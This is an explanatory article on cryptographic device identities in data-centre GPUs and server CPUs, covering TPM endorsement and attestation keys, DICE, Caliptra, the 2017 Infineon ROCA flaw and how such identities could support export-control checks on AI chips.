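# Vendor-signed device identities in GPUs and server CPUs, and their use for chip governance

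## What is a signed device identity, and how is it checked?

A signed device identity is a cryptographic key inside a chip, together with a certificate in which the chip's maker confirms that the key belongs to that particular chip. Many data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and server processors (CPUs) now leave the factory with one. Someone who has never seen the machine can send the chip a challenge over a network and learn from the reply who made the chip and which individual chip it is. The reply usually also covers the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the device.

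Chipmakers built these identities for customers of confidential computing. A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust the provider's staff, who could read the machine's memory. In confidential-computing mode, the processor isolates the customer's data from whoever operates the machine. The customer needs proof of this before sending anything sensitive, because a dishonest operator could run software that imitates a protected processor. The chip provides that proof by signing with a key that only a genuine chip holds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system for GPUs as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so customers have few other reasons to trust it. Proposals for governing AI chips would use the same certificates to tell one chip from another. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI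 chips to China, and officials need to identify individual chips before they can check whether each is still with its declared buyer. Because makers already install these identities, a regulator could start with them instead of waiting for new hardware.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. With the private key *sk* the owner computes a signature on a message *m*:

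σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Anyone with the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns true only if the signature σ matches both the exact message *m* and the key pair. Nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from a well-chosen public key, so a valid signature is good evidence that whoever made it had access to the private key.

A public key doesn't show whose it is, so a certificate attaches a name to it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the specification for certificates on the internet, defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, with the binding asserted by a trusted authority's signature. On the web, the subject is typically a domain name. In a device certificate, it is one chip or one machine, and the authority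 is usually the manufacturer. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide to checking routers and switches, lists the contents of a device certificate as the public half of a key pair unique to the device, an identifying string (normally the serial number), and a signature that leads back to the manufacturer's root key. The certificate doesn't have to be secret and can be sent by any route, because anyone who receives it can check the signature.

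Checking that signature requires the signer's public key, but a checker starts with only a few public keys they have reason to trust. Certificate chains let the checker extend that trust to other keys. A maker might use its root key to certify a key for one product line, and use the product-line key to certify individual chips. The checker works upwards, testing each certificate with the key in the next one, until they reach the root certificate. The maker signs the root certificate with the root key itself, which doesn't prove where the certificate came from, because anyone can create a self-signed certificate with a well-known company's name on it. The checker therefore has to get the genuine root certificate in advance through a trustworthy channel, because every later conclusion depends on it.

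A certificate can also become untrustworthy before it expires, most seriously when someone steals the private key. The authority then revokes the certificate. Cooper and colleagues describe a signed, time-stamped list of revoked certificates, which the authority reissues at regular intervals, such as hourly, daily or weekly. A checker who relies on a weekly list may accept a revoked certificate for up to a week. An online query can shorten this delay considerably, but the checker then has to trust the service that answers, whereas a signed list can safely come from any server.

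### A label, a number and a key

Computer hardware had identifying numbers long before it had certified keys. All of these identifiers are still used, and they differ in what someone must do to forge them.

The simplest device identity is the printed serial number. Nvidia (2023) tells owners to look for it on a sticker with a bar code, usually on the card's rear plate. Falsifying it requires no technical skill, since a person can print a new label or move an existing one. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a federal indictment unsealed in March 2026. According to the office, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in 2024 and 2025 as their supposed end user, while the defendants arranged for servers to go on to China.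 To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Fortune (2026) identified the manufacturer as Supermicro and the chips the buyers wanted as Nvidia's. No court has yet tested these allegations.

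Software can also read identifying numbers from the chip. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for managing GPUs, lists several. The serial number matches the one on the board's label, and several GPUs on one board may share it. The UUID identifies an individual GPU and doesn't match any label. There is also a 64-bit per-device identifier. Nvidia calls the serial number and the UUID immutable, which may well be true of the values in the hardware, but a remote inspector sees only what the software prints.

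Intel ran into this problem in 1999, when it announced a unique number in each new processor. *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999) describes the machine instruction that let software read it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected in *Intel's Processor ID* (1999) that the number would not secure anything. He compared the scheme to a national identity card that shopkeepers are not allowed to look at, so they have to ask customers for their numbers and accept the answers. A website that requests a processor's number has no way to verify whether the response came from the chip or from a patch in the operating system. A forger therefore has to alter software on a machine they already control, which is harder than moving a sticker but well within the ability of a competent administrator.

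Schneier did see one good use for the number, a database of stolen processors that manufacturers, resellers and customers could consult before buying. Such a database works because an honest buyer wants the true number and has no reason to tamper with the software. An operator who is hiding a diverted chip has every reason to. (Schneier also asked whether computers were dangerous enough to track individually, like handguns and automobiles, and doubted it.)

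A signing key lets an inspector check a chip's identity without trusting a number that someone else reports. The chip receives an unpredictable value and returns a signature on it, which the inspector checks against the maker's certificate. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page from the confidential-computing vendor Edgeless Systems, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 GPU during production and certifies the matching public key. Altering the operating system does not help a forger, because the operating system does not have the key. A replica with no working chip inside cannot produce a signature at all. To pass the check without the genuine chip, a forger must extract the key from the silicon, steal it at the factory if the maker generates keys outside the chip, or trick the maker into certifying the forger's own key. A forger who still has access to the genuine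 chip could also forward the value to it and send back its signature, a weakness that needs separate treatment.

### Identity and attestation

Fedorkow and colleagues describe device identity and software measurement as two interlocking mechanisms. Device identity lets a network's managers confirm that the equipment on their network is the equipment they ordered, and software measurement shows whether it started up with authentic software. Each is of limited use without the other, because a genuine chip may be running firmware that an attacker has modified, and even a perfect firmware report is of little use if nobody can tell which machine produced it.

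Attestation joins the two in one signed report. It begins at the root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code that hold the device's secret. Every later check relies on this root. As the device starts, code at each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. The recorded hash is called a measurement. Nvidia introduced an on-chip root of trust and this measured start-up to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

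Devices commonly sign these reports with a separate attestation key. Fedorkow and colleagues explain why for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. An identity key has to sign whatever random value a checker sends, so an attacker who controls the machine could submit the hash of an invented report and get a valid signature on it. The attestation key avoids this by signing only reports that the chip assembled itself. With two keys, however, a compromised device could prove its own identity and then hand over a report from an uncompromised device. In the TPM scheme, the manufacturer prevents this by putting the same serial number in both keys' certificates.

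The usual vocabulary for the parties comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. In RFC 9334, an informational document from January 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define four main roles:

- The **attester** is the device, which produces the evidence.
- The **verifier** judges the evidence against a policy.
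- The **relying party** acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing data or refusing a connection.
- The **endorser**, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure itself and sign honestly.

Another party, again typically the manufacturer, publishes the reference values, which are the approved measurements that the verifier compares with the device's own. One organisation can fill several of these roles. If a chipmaker certifies the chip, publishes the approved measurements and runs the verification service, the relying party can check very little independently.

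Results can reach the relying party by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device gets a signed result from the verifier and can show it to several relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose an agency wants to check a GPU with serial number 70412 in a data centre abroad. At the factory, the maker wrote a random secret into the GPU's fuses. The chip derives its identity key from that secret, and the maker signed a device certificate for the key. The identity key certifies an attestation key. The agency runs the verifier and is also the relying party.

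1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number that it will never use again, and sends it to the chip through the data centre's network.
2. The chip joins the nonce to the measurements from its last start-up and signs the result: σ = Sign(attestation key, nonce ‖ measurements), where ‖ means "followed by". It returns the report, the signature and its certificates.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the attestation public key and compares the nonce with the one it sent. A different nonce suggests that someone has replayed an old reply. If the reply took longer than the verifier's policy allows, the verifier treats it as stale.
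4. The verifier follows the chain. The identity key's public half confirms the attestation key's certificate, the maker's product-line key confirms the device certificate for 70412, and the root key confirms the product-line certificate. The root has to match the copy that the agency obtained beforehand.
5. The verifier fetches the maker's current revocation list and looks for each certificate in the chain.
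6. The verifier compares the measurements with the maker's signed reference values. If one of them belongs to a firmware version with a known flaw, the agency's policy determines whether the chip still passes.

If every step succeeds, the agency knows that chip 70412, or somebody with a copy of its attestation key, signed the report after the nonce went out, and that the maker had approved the firmware recorded at start-up. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the device may have recorded the values long before it signed them. For example, a server that last restarted in March can send measurements from March under a signature made today.

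The agency still does not know where the chip is, because Fedorkow and colleagues expressly leave geographic location out of their procedure and none of the six steps depends on it. The agency also does not know what the chip is computing, because measurements of the start-up firmware do not describe the programs that customers run afterwards. It also has to trust that the silicon has not been tampered with. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) reviewed the ways of testing chips for malicious alterations and found none that could settle definitively whether someone had tampered with a given chip. A valid certificate shows that the maker vouched for a key, but a chip altered during design or manufacture could still pass every step.

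The manufacturer's endorsement also doesn't show who owns a device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to control access to its network. The company wants to admit only its own laptops, but every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer would pass the check. The company therefore has to keep its own record of which device keys belong to its laptops. An agency would need the same kind of record to know whether the right party had chip 70412.

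## What did TPM certificates show about giving every machine an identity?

Personal computers and servers had maker-certified keys long before GPUs did. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores these keys and a record of the software that a machine loads as it starts. An industry alliance published the first TPM specification in 2001, and its successor, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), now maintains the standard. The traditional TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. According to *HyperEnclave* (2022), a paper on isolating sensitive programs, nearly all makers of PCs and servers use TPMs, and Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have versions that run as firmware.

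Every TPM has a unique endorsement key, and the TPM's maker signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The early specifications required the chip to generate this key itself, so that the private half would never exist anywhere else. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024), a study of 78 TPM firmware versions from six vendors, explains why TCG later relaxed the rule. Most endorsement keys are RSA keys, and generating one requires a random search for two large prime numbers. A separate TPM chip finds them in seconds on average but sometimes needs minutes, and a whole production batch has to wait for its slowest chip. Makers may now avoid this delay by generating the keys on other equipment and loading them into the chips, and the study found signs of this in TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton. An attacker who broke into that equipment could steal keys before the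 chips shipped.

### From endorsement key to attestation key

A TPM reports on its machine through registers that software can add to but not overwrite. During start-up, each stage measures the next, and the TPM combines the measurement with the value already in a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function. The final value depends on every measurement and their order, and only a restart clears it. When a verifier requests a report, the TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce.

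The endorsement key cannot sign this report. According to *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, a tutorial for developers, every TPM that follows version 2.0 of the standard must have an endorsement key that only decrypts, although the virtual TPMs in Google's cloud also have one that signs. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, explains that the TPM has to generate a separate attestation key for signing. The verifier then needs evidence that this new key is inside the same TPM, and the endorsement key can't sign a certificate to confirm it.

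Credential activation gets around the problem by giving the TPM something to decrypt. Google's *Credential Activation* describes the procedure as an exchange between a machine and a server:

1. The machine sends the server the public halves of both keys and the attestation key's properties, such as whether the key can leave the TPM. The server checks the endorsement key's certificate against the TPM maker's root.
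2. The server picks a random secret *s* and computes an encrypted challenge, *c* = Enc(endorsement key, *s*, name of attestation key). The name is a hash of the attestation key's public half and its properties.
3. The machine passes *c* to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it and checks whether it holds a key with exactly that name. It releases *s* only if it does.
4. The machine returns *s*, and the server compares it with the original.

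Suppose an attacker has a genuine TPM but created the attestation key in ordinary software, where they can copy it or use it to sign invented reports. The attacker fails at step 3 because the TPM doesn't hold that key. An attacker without the TPM can't decrypt *c*. After a correct answer, the server can sign a certificate for the attestation key, and later verifiers need only that certificate.

### Keeping the permanent key private

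An endorsement key normally stays the same for the life of the chip. If a laptop sent it to every website and network, their operators could compare records and track the machine, and usually its user. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) therefore calls for strong protection on PCs and phones against linking a machine's identity to its owner without the owner's permission. Credential activation helps because it uses the endorsement key only when a new attestation key needs a certificate.

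Someone still has to see the endorsement key at that point. This can be a privacy CA, a certificate authority that performs credential activation and then certifies the attestation key without naming the endorsement key. A machine can use a different attestation key for each service, so the services can't tell from the certificates that they are dealing with the same TPM. The privacy CA can still link the keys, so the owner has to trust it not to keep or share its records. Direct anonymous attestation removes the need for that trust. The TPM gets a credential from an issuer once, then proves mathematically that it holds such a credential without revealing which one. Even if the issuer and the verifier cooperate, they can't work out which TPM produced the proof.

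Makers built anonymous attestation into most TPMs, but some have since dropped it. Svenda and colleagues found the algorithm in 89% of the firmware versions they tested for it, but TCG no longer requires it on PCs and Nuvoton has removed it from its newer firmware. The 89% also measures support, and actual use may be far lower. For example, Microsoft's Device Health Attestation service, which companies use to check how their Windows machines started, relies on ordinary certificates for either the attestation key or the endorsement key.

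TCG treats routers, switches and industrial controllers differently from PCs. These machines have to prove which device they are in normal operation, so their makers can install a named identity certificate in the factory. A data-centre GPU is closer to a switch than to a laptop, since it doesn't travel with one person. AMD and Intel still had to make their own privacy choices about how easily outsiders should be able to recognise their server processors.

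### Deployment and enrolment

In 2023, researchers at the security company Quarkslab disclosed two flaws in TPM 2.0. TechRadar's *This new TPM 2.0 security flaw could spell big trouble* put the number of devices potentially at risk in the billions. This is a loose estimate, but PC makers had been adding TPM 2.0 to motherboards since mid-2016, and Microsoft required it for Windows 11, released in 2021. Many recent PCs already had a TPM by then, sometimes as firmware that the owner had to switch on, so the requirement mainly let software developers count on having one. Windows 11 requires only that a TPM be present, and the requirement creates no public record of who owns the machine.

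Companies have to keep that record themselves. In Microsoft's certificate service for company networks, an administrator can accept any TPM whose endorsement certificate leads to a trusted manufacturer, or only TPMs whose endorsement keys are on the company's own list. Encryption Consulting's *What TPM Key Attestation Actually Proves* recommends the list for high-security government and financial systems, which need to control exactly which devices can get certificates. The company can also install its own certificate, which TCG compares to an asset tag, on each machine. The manufacturer's certificate stays in place, so the next owner can enrol the machine in the same way.

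### Certifying the parts inside a machine

The endorsement certificate covers only the TPM, while the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) platform certificate ties a signed list of the machine's parts to one TPM. Embedded Computing Design's *Add Trust to Your Supply Chain* describes how the computer maker permanently mounts the TPM and then binds the platform certificate to its endorsement key. Under the *TCG Platform Certificate Profile*, the list can include each component's manufacturer, model and serial number. A reseller who later changes the machine can add a delta certificate, which records the change and links back to the earlier certificate.

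The US military and intelligence agencies have pushed for these certificates. The National Security Agency released acceptance-test software that lets a buyer check that a new machine comes from its claimed manufacturer and contains the agreed parts. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that organisations require platform certificates when they buy motherboards and chassis. Dell sells machines with a similar signed component list, and its *How to Keep Device Trust Close to the Vest* presents this as meeting recent Department of Defense guidance.

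Such a list is less useful against a dishonest owner. If a GPU on the list has no key of its own, the buyer's software can only read the serial number that the GPU reports and compare it with the certificate. This can catch a supplier who has swapped a part, but an owner hiding a missing GPU could fake the number, as was also possible with Intel's processor serial numbers.

### The 2017 Infineon flaw

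In January 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered a flaw, now known as ROCA, in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. Software on the chips chose the prime numbers for RSA keys from far too small a set, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the public one. Nemec, Sys and colleagues estimated in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, including smartcards, identity cards and TPMs. Of the 41 laptop models they tested, 10 had TPMs that produced weak keys.

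The team's public notice, *ROCA: Vulnerable RSA Generation* (2017), estimated that breaking one 2048-bit key, the usual length in TPMs, would cost up to about $40,000 in rented computing time. An attacker could afford that for a valuable target, but not for millions of machines. Products with the flaw had passed certification under two leading security standards, and chips with the flaw had been on sale since at least 2012.

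The repair required work from several companies and from the machines' owners. The researchers warned Infineon on 1 February and went public on 16 October. Infineon wrote new TPM firmware, and Svenda and colleagues note that a corrected version passed security certification within six months of the warning, which they consider notably fast. According to Infineon's *TPM update*, makers of computers and operating systems then had to deliver the firmware to users. Microsoft instructed administrators in *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) to install a Windows patch before the firmware. Installing the firmware first would leave them unable to tell whether a machine had been affected.

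New firmware also left the old weak keys in use. Administrators had to clear the TPM and create new keys for each service that depended on it, such as disk encryption or network login. Android Authority reported that the Chromebook update was optional and likely to erase the user's local data. Microsoft was still revising its instructions in January 2018, almost a year after Infineon learned of the flaw. The last steps were up to each owner, so the weak keys did not all go out of use at once.

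Estonia could act more decisively than Microsoft, which had to ask each organisation to find its own affected machines, because the state had issued its national identity cards and knew who held them. Its information-systems authority issued an alert on 30 August covering 750,000 cards, according to the security company Sophos. On 3 November the authorities blocked the vulnerable cards and began issuing new certificates for them, as anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) recounts.

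The manufacturing shortcut that TCG had allowed may have protected the TPMs' endorsement keys from the flaw. Svenda and colleagues found that the endorsement keys on affected Infineon TPMs did not have the weak pattern, which indicates that equipment outside the chips generated them. They had only two such keys to examine, so the evidence is limited. It is consistent with Microsoft's advice at the time that companies running their own health-attestation servers should check endorsement certificates instead of attestation certificates.

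Weak endorsement keys would have been much harder to repair. An attacker with the private half of one could pass credential activation for an attestation key made in ordinary software, and verifiers would trust any false report signed with that attestation key. The owner couldn't generate a replacement endorsement key, because the maker installs it permanently. Nemec and colleagues considered it almost impossible to replace only the TPM in a laptop, so organisations would have had to buy new machines.

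Even a prompt update may not protect keys that have already been used. Svenda and colleagues later found a flaw in some of Intel's firmware TPMs that lets an attacker recover a private key from only nine signatures. Anyone who saved nine signatures made before the update can still recover the key.

### Nvidia's switch trays

Nvidia now uses TPMs in some of its own data-centre equipment and certifies their attestation keys itself. A switch tray is a unit in a server rack that contains the chips connecting GPUs to one another. In documentation updated in March 2026, Nvidia lists these keys for it:

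| Key | Certified by | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia identity root | Itself | Certifies the authority for TPM identities |
| TPM identity authority | Nvidia identity root | Certifies the factory authorities |
| Factory authority | TPM identity authority | Certifies individual devices at one factory |
| Attestation key | Factory authority | Signs attestation reports |
| Endorsement key | TPM manufacturer | Decrypts, to prove possession of the TPM |

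The TPM manufacturer therefore vouches that each tray's TPM is genuine, and Nvidia vouches that the attestation key belongs to an Nvidia product. Because the tray arrives with its attestation key already certified, a customer can request a signed report immediately, without credential activation or a privacy CA. This arrangement does not hide which device is answering, which is consistent with TCG's approach to network equipment.

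Separate factory authorities also limit the damage if someone steals a factory's signing key. Nvidia could revoke that factory's authority without affecting trays made elsewhere. But the factory's genuine trays would need new certificates, and Nvidia would have to reach customers who had already installed those trays.

Much of this would work equally well for AI accelerators, meaning GPUs and other chips designed for AI. The maker can certify an attestation key in the factory and put a separate authority at each site. It also needs a way to replace weak keys in chips it has already sold. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* notes that device identities and attestation keys may have to stay secure for decades. Within that time, quantum computers could become able to break the RSA keys that most TPMs use.

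The TPM is a poor tool for tracking accelerators, because it identifies the motherboard and not the processors on it. Someone could remove all eight GPUs from a server and ship them abroad, and the server's endorsement key would still pass every check. Checking the server's parts against its platform certificate again might show that the GPUs were gone, but it wouldn't help an inspector identify them in another machine with a different TPM. TCG's overview notes that one computer contains many smaller ones, such as disk controllers and graphics accelerators, often from different suppliers and each with its own root of trust. For parts that can't accommodate a full TPM, TCG developed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which needs very little extra circuitry and can be built into a processor.

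## How do DICE and Caliptra turn a fused secret into certified keys?

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a small part of a chip that runs first whenever the chip starts and begins recomputing the chip's keys. Unlike a TPM, which stores its permanent keys, a DICE chip needs to store only one permanent secret, the unique device secret (UDS), which is usually a random value in its fuses. The chip's keys depend on this secret and on the firmware, so altering the firmware changes the keys. The Trusted Computing Group's standard, *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), defines how the engine works.

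### From the secret to a chain of keys

After a reset, only the engine can read the UDS. It hashes the first code that will run after it, the first measured code (FMC), and combines the hash with the secret. The standard allows two formulas:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, and the Trusted Computing Group notes that it protects the UDS better than a plain hash. Either formula produces the compound device identifier (CDI). Despite its name, the CDI is a secret value that the chip uses to generate keys. Someone who has the CDI and a copy of the firmware still can't calculate the UDS, because both formulas are one-way. The engine then blocks access to the UDS, erases any copies from memory and passes the CDI to the first measured code. Earlier versions of the standard called this code the "first mutable code", and chipmakers'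 documents often still do. The group changed the term because on some chips nobody can modify that code.

Each layer of firmware repeats the procedure for the next. If *C*ₙ is the secret of layer *n* and *L*ₙ₊₁ is the code of the next layer, then:

*C*ₙ₊₁ = HMAC(*C*ₙ, H(*L*ₙ₊₁))

(*sk*ₙ, *pk*ₙ) = KeyGen(*C*ₙ)

Certificateₙ₊₁ = Sign(*sk*ₙ, *pk*ₙ₊₁ ‖ H(*L*ₙ₊₁))

KeyGen always produces the same key pair from the same secret, so the chip can discard its keys when it powers down and recompute them later. According to Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification*, each layer must not reveal the secret it received. The maker signs one certificate in the factory, for the lowest key, and the chip can sign all later certificates without contacting the maker.

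### An example with two firmware versions

Suppose a chip has permanent boot code and updatable firmware. The maker has certified the identity key, which comes from *C*₀ = HMAC(UDS, H(boot code)). The owner installs version 1 of the firmware and later version 2. An attacker then replaces version 2 with an altered copy that sends false reports.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
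| Device secret | UDS | Same | Same |
| Identity key | *K*₀ | Same | Same |
| Firmware's secret | HMAC(*C*₀, H(v1)) | HMAC(*C*₀, H(v2)) | HMAC(*C*₀, H(altered)) |
| Firmware's signing key | *K*₁ | *K*₂ | *K*₃ |
| Hash in that key's certificate | H(v1) | H(v2) | H(altered) |

*K*₀ has signed the certificates for *K*₁ and *K*₂, so a verifier can tell that both reports came from the same chip. The certificates also show which version signed each report.

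The altered copy can sign a report stating that it is version 2, but only with *K*₃, and the certificate for *K*₃ contains the hash that the boot code calculated from the altered code before starting it. To sign with *K*₂, the attacker would need either *C*₀, which the boot code has already erased, or the secret that the chip derives only when it loads the exact code of version 2.

This protection fails if approved firmware leaks its own secret. An attacker who extracts version 1's secret can compute *K*₁ on any computer and sign as that chip running version 1. Installing version 2 automatically gives the chip a new key, whereas owners of TPMs with the Infineon flaw had to clear the TPM and create new keys themselves. But the certificate for *K*₁ remains valid, so verifiers also have to stop accepting version 1. Firmware updates do not help if the attacker learns *C*₀ or the UDS.

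The identity key in this example stays constant only because the boot code does. If a maker changes the first measured code, the chip derives a different identity key, which no longer matches the factory certificate. The standard lets makers decide how often this happens. If the code is in read-only memory, the identity can last as long as the chip, which a chip registry would need. The standard also lets makers update the engine itself, which does not normally change the CDI. Customers therefore have to trust the maker's update process, because they can't tell from the keys that the engine has changed.

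### BlueField-3's six certificates

Nvidia already ships DICE certificates in BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card has a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6. L1 to L3 come with the card's software image. Nvidia adds L4 during production and stores it in write-protected memory.

The card creates L5 and L6 each time it starts and keeps them in memory that is erased when the power goes off. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware. L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and its private key signs the card's measurements. Another component can request the whole chain through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for exchanging certificates and measurements between devices.

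BlueField-3 labels these hashes differently from the standard. Each extra field in a certificate has a numeric code that software uses to determine how to read it. Nvidia followed a draft from the Trusted Computing Group and put the firmware hash under code 2.23.133.5.4.1, which the group's registry reserves for a different structure, called TCBINFO. Software that follows the registry strictly could therefore misread or reject the field. A verifier for several makers' products would need a special rule for this card.

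Customers can install their own certificate chains in additional slots on BlueField-3. Nvidia doesn't allow this on its external roots of trust, which also have DICE certificates but support only chains that lead to Nvidia's own root.

### Who created Caliptra, and why

DICE defines the derivation but leaves each maker to design the hardware that performs it. Caliptra is an open-source design for that hardware, which a maker can build into its own processor, network chip or storage controller. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* instead reports that the other three companies announced the project and Nvidia joined later. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, publishes the main specifications. The CHIPS Alliance, part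 of the Linux Foundation, hosts the code.

Caliptra's founders wanted roots of trust to have consistent security properties. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip* describes the existing ones as inconsistent, which companies tried to compensate for by adding another root of trust on the motherboard. SemiAnalysis spoke to engineers at the launch and expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips they buy. Such a requirement could spread the design faster than a voluntary standard, because few suppliers can afford to lose both customers.

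Putting the root of trust inside the processor also makes it harder to bypass. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat the checks of a separate security chip by inserting a device between that chip and the firmware memory. An internal root of trust also moves with the processor, so a GPU with Caliptra inside would keep its identity when moved to another server.

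Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the full version of Caliptra, about 62% of them in cryptographic hardware. A modern data-centre processor has tens of billions of transistors, so the space Caliptra takes up is unlikely to deter a chipmaker.

### What the boot code does

Caliptra's boot code is permanent, and it builds most of the chain before any updatable firmware runs. Below, KDF is a key-derivation function based on HMAC, and the words in quotation marks are fixed labels. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* boot specification sets out the following steps after a full restart:

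1. The hardware decrypts the UDS, which the fuses hold in encrypted form, and places it in a key vault that software cannot read. It does the same with the field entropy, a random value that the owner can add. It then clears the decryption key.
2. The boot code derives the manufacturer's secret, *C*ᴵ = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi"), and from it the initial device identity key (IDevID).
3. It derives the owner's secret, *C*ᴸ = HMAC(HMAC(*C*ᴵ, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy), and from it the local device identity key (LDevID). The IDevID signs a certificate for the LDevID, and the boot code erases the IDevID's private half.
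4. It checks the firmware's signatures. Both the chip's vendor and its owner must have signed, and the firmware's security version must not be lower than the minimum recorded in the fuses.
5. It derives the first firmware secret, *C*ᶠ = KDF(*C*ᴸ, "alias_fmc_cdi", *R*). *R* is a register value that covers the first stage of firmware, the public keys of its signers and whether anyone has unlocked debugging. The boot code generates an alias key from *C*ᶠ, certifies it with the LDevID and erases the LDevID's private half.

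The first-stage firmware then derives and certifies another alias key for the main firmware. The main firmware certifies the keys that sign attestation reports.

| Key | What it depends on | Who signs its certificate | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | UDS | The chip's vendor | Never in normal use |
| LDevID | UDS and field entropy | IDevID | When the owner adds field entropy |
| First alias key | All of the above, plus the first stage of firmware, its signers and the debug state | LDevID | When any of these changes |
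| Main alias key | All of the above, plus the main firmware | First alias key | When any of these changes |

A verifier therefore never gets a signature directly from the IDevID. The IDevID's private key is gone before the chip can answer a challenge, so the verifier sees only the LDevID certificate that the key signed earlier. This keeps an attacker from using the IDevID to sign arbitrary data, because the IDevID signs only its own certificate request and the LDevID certificate.

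If someone unlocks debugging on a finished chip, the hardware clears the key vault and replaces the UDS with a publicly known value, so the chip can no longer produce its normal keys. The boot code also accepts a command that permanently overwrites the UDS, for use when an owner retires or transfers a chip. After that, the chip could no longer prove its original identity to a regulator, but the overwrite would not let it impersonate another chip.

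Owners often update firmware without restarting the machine, so a verifier that checks only the current firmware can miss earlier tampering. For example, one chip may go from version A directly to C, while another goes through version B, which has a flaw. Both now run C, but an attacker may have used the flaw in B to tamper with the second chip. Caliptra keeps one record of the current firmware and, in a register that works like a TPM's, a cumulative record of everything that has run since the last full restart. The verifier compares the cumulative record with a log of updates to see whether B ran during that time.

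Changing the keys with every update would also make old data unreadable if the chip had encrypted it with a firmware key. Caliptra solves this with a series of keys, one for each security version *v*:

*K*ᵥ = F(*K*ᵥ₊₁)

Firmware with security version 5 can compute the keys for versions 4 and below, so it can read their data. Because F is a one-way function, version 4 firmware cannot compute the key for version 5, so an attacker who reinstalls old firmware can't read newer data.

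### How the factory certifies the key

The IDevID needs a certificate from the chip's vendor. The CHIPS Alliance describes how the factory obtains one:

1. The factory writes the UDS into the fuses and puts the chip in manufacturing mode.
2. Test equipment asks for a certificate signing request, usually through the chip's debug port.
3. The boot code derives the IDevID and places its public half in the request. It signs the request with the private half, to prove that it has that key.
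4. The equipment sends the request to the vendor's certificate authority, which runs on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing signing keys.
5. The authority signs a certificate for the IDevID. The expiry date is 31 December 9999, so in practice the certificate doesn't expire.

The signature in step 3 shows that the requester has the private key, but the key could be on an ordinary computer. Under version 1 of Caliptra, an attacker between the chip and the certificate authority could replace the chip's request with one for their own key. The vendor would then issue a genuine certificate for a chip that didn't exist. In version 2, the chip adds an authentication code to the request, which it computes with a vendor secret in its key vault. An authority that knows the secret can reject a substituted request. This does not stop an attacker who has stolen the secret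 or who controls the authority.

Version 2 also lets the chip generate its own UDS with an internal random number generator. In version 1, outside equipment generated the UDS and loaded it into the chip, so it could be stolen, just as TPM endorsement keys generated outside the chip can be. Vendors can still use the older method.

### A second identity for the owner

The vendor can't renew the IDevID, so anyone who stole the UDS in the factory could impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. The LDevID gives owners some protection. When a new chip arrives, its owner can tell it to write random field entropy into unused fuses. After a reset, the chip has a new LDevID, which a thief who has only the UDS can't derive. The owner records the new key and then accepts only reports that chain back to it.

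The CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the IDevID's signature alone when they record the LDevID key. A thief with the UDS can also use the IDevID, and could sign a certificate for a false LDevID and send it over the network. Owners therefore need another way to confirm that the key came from the chip in front of them, such as a direct connection.

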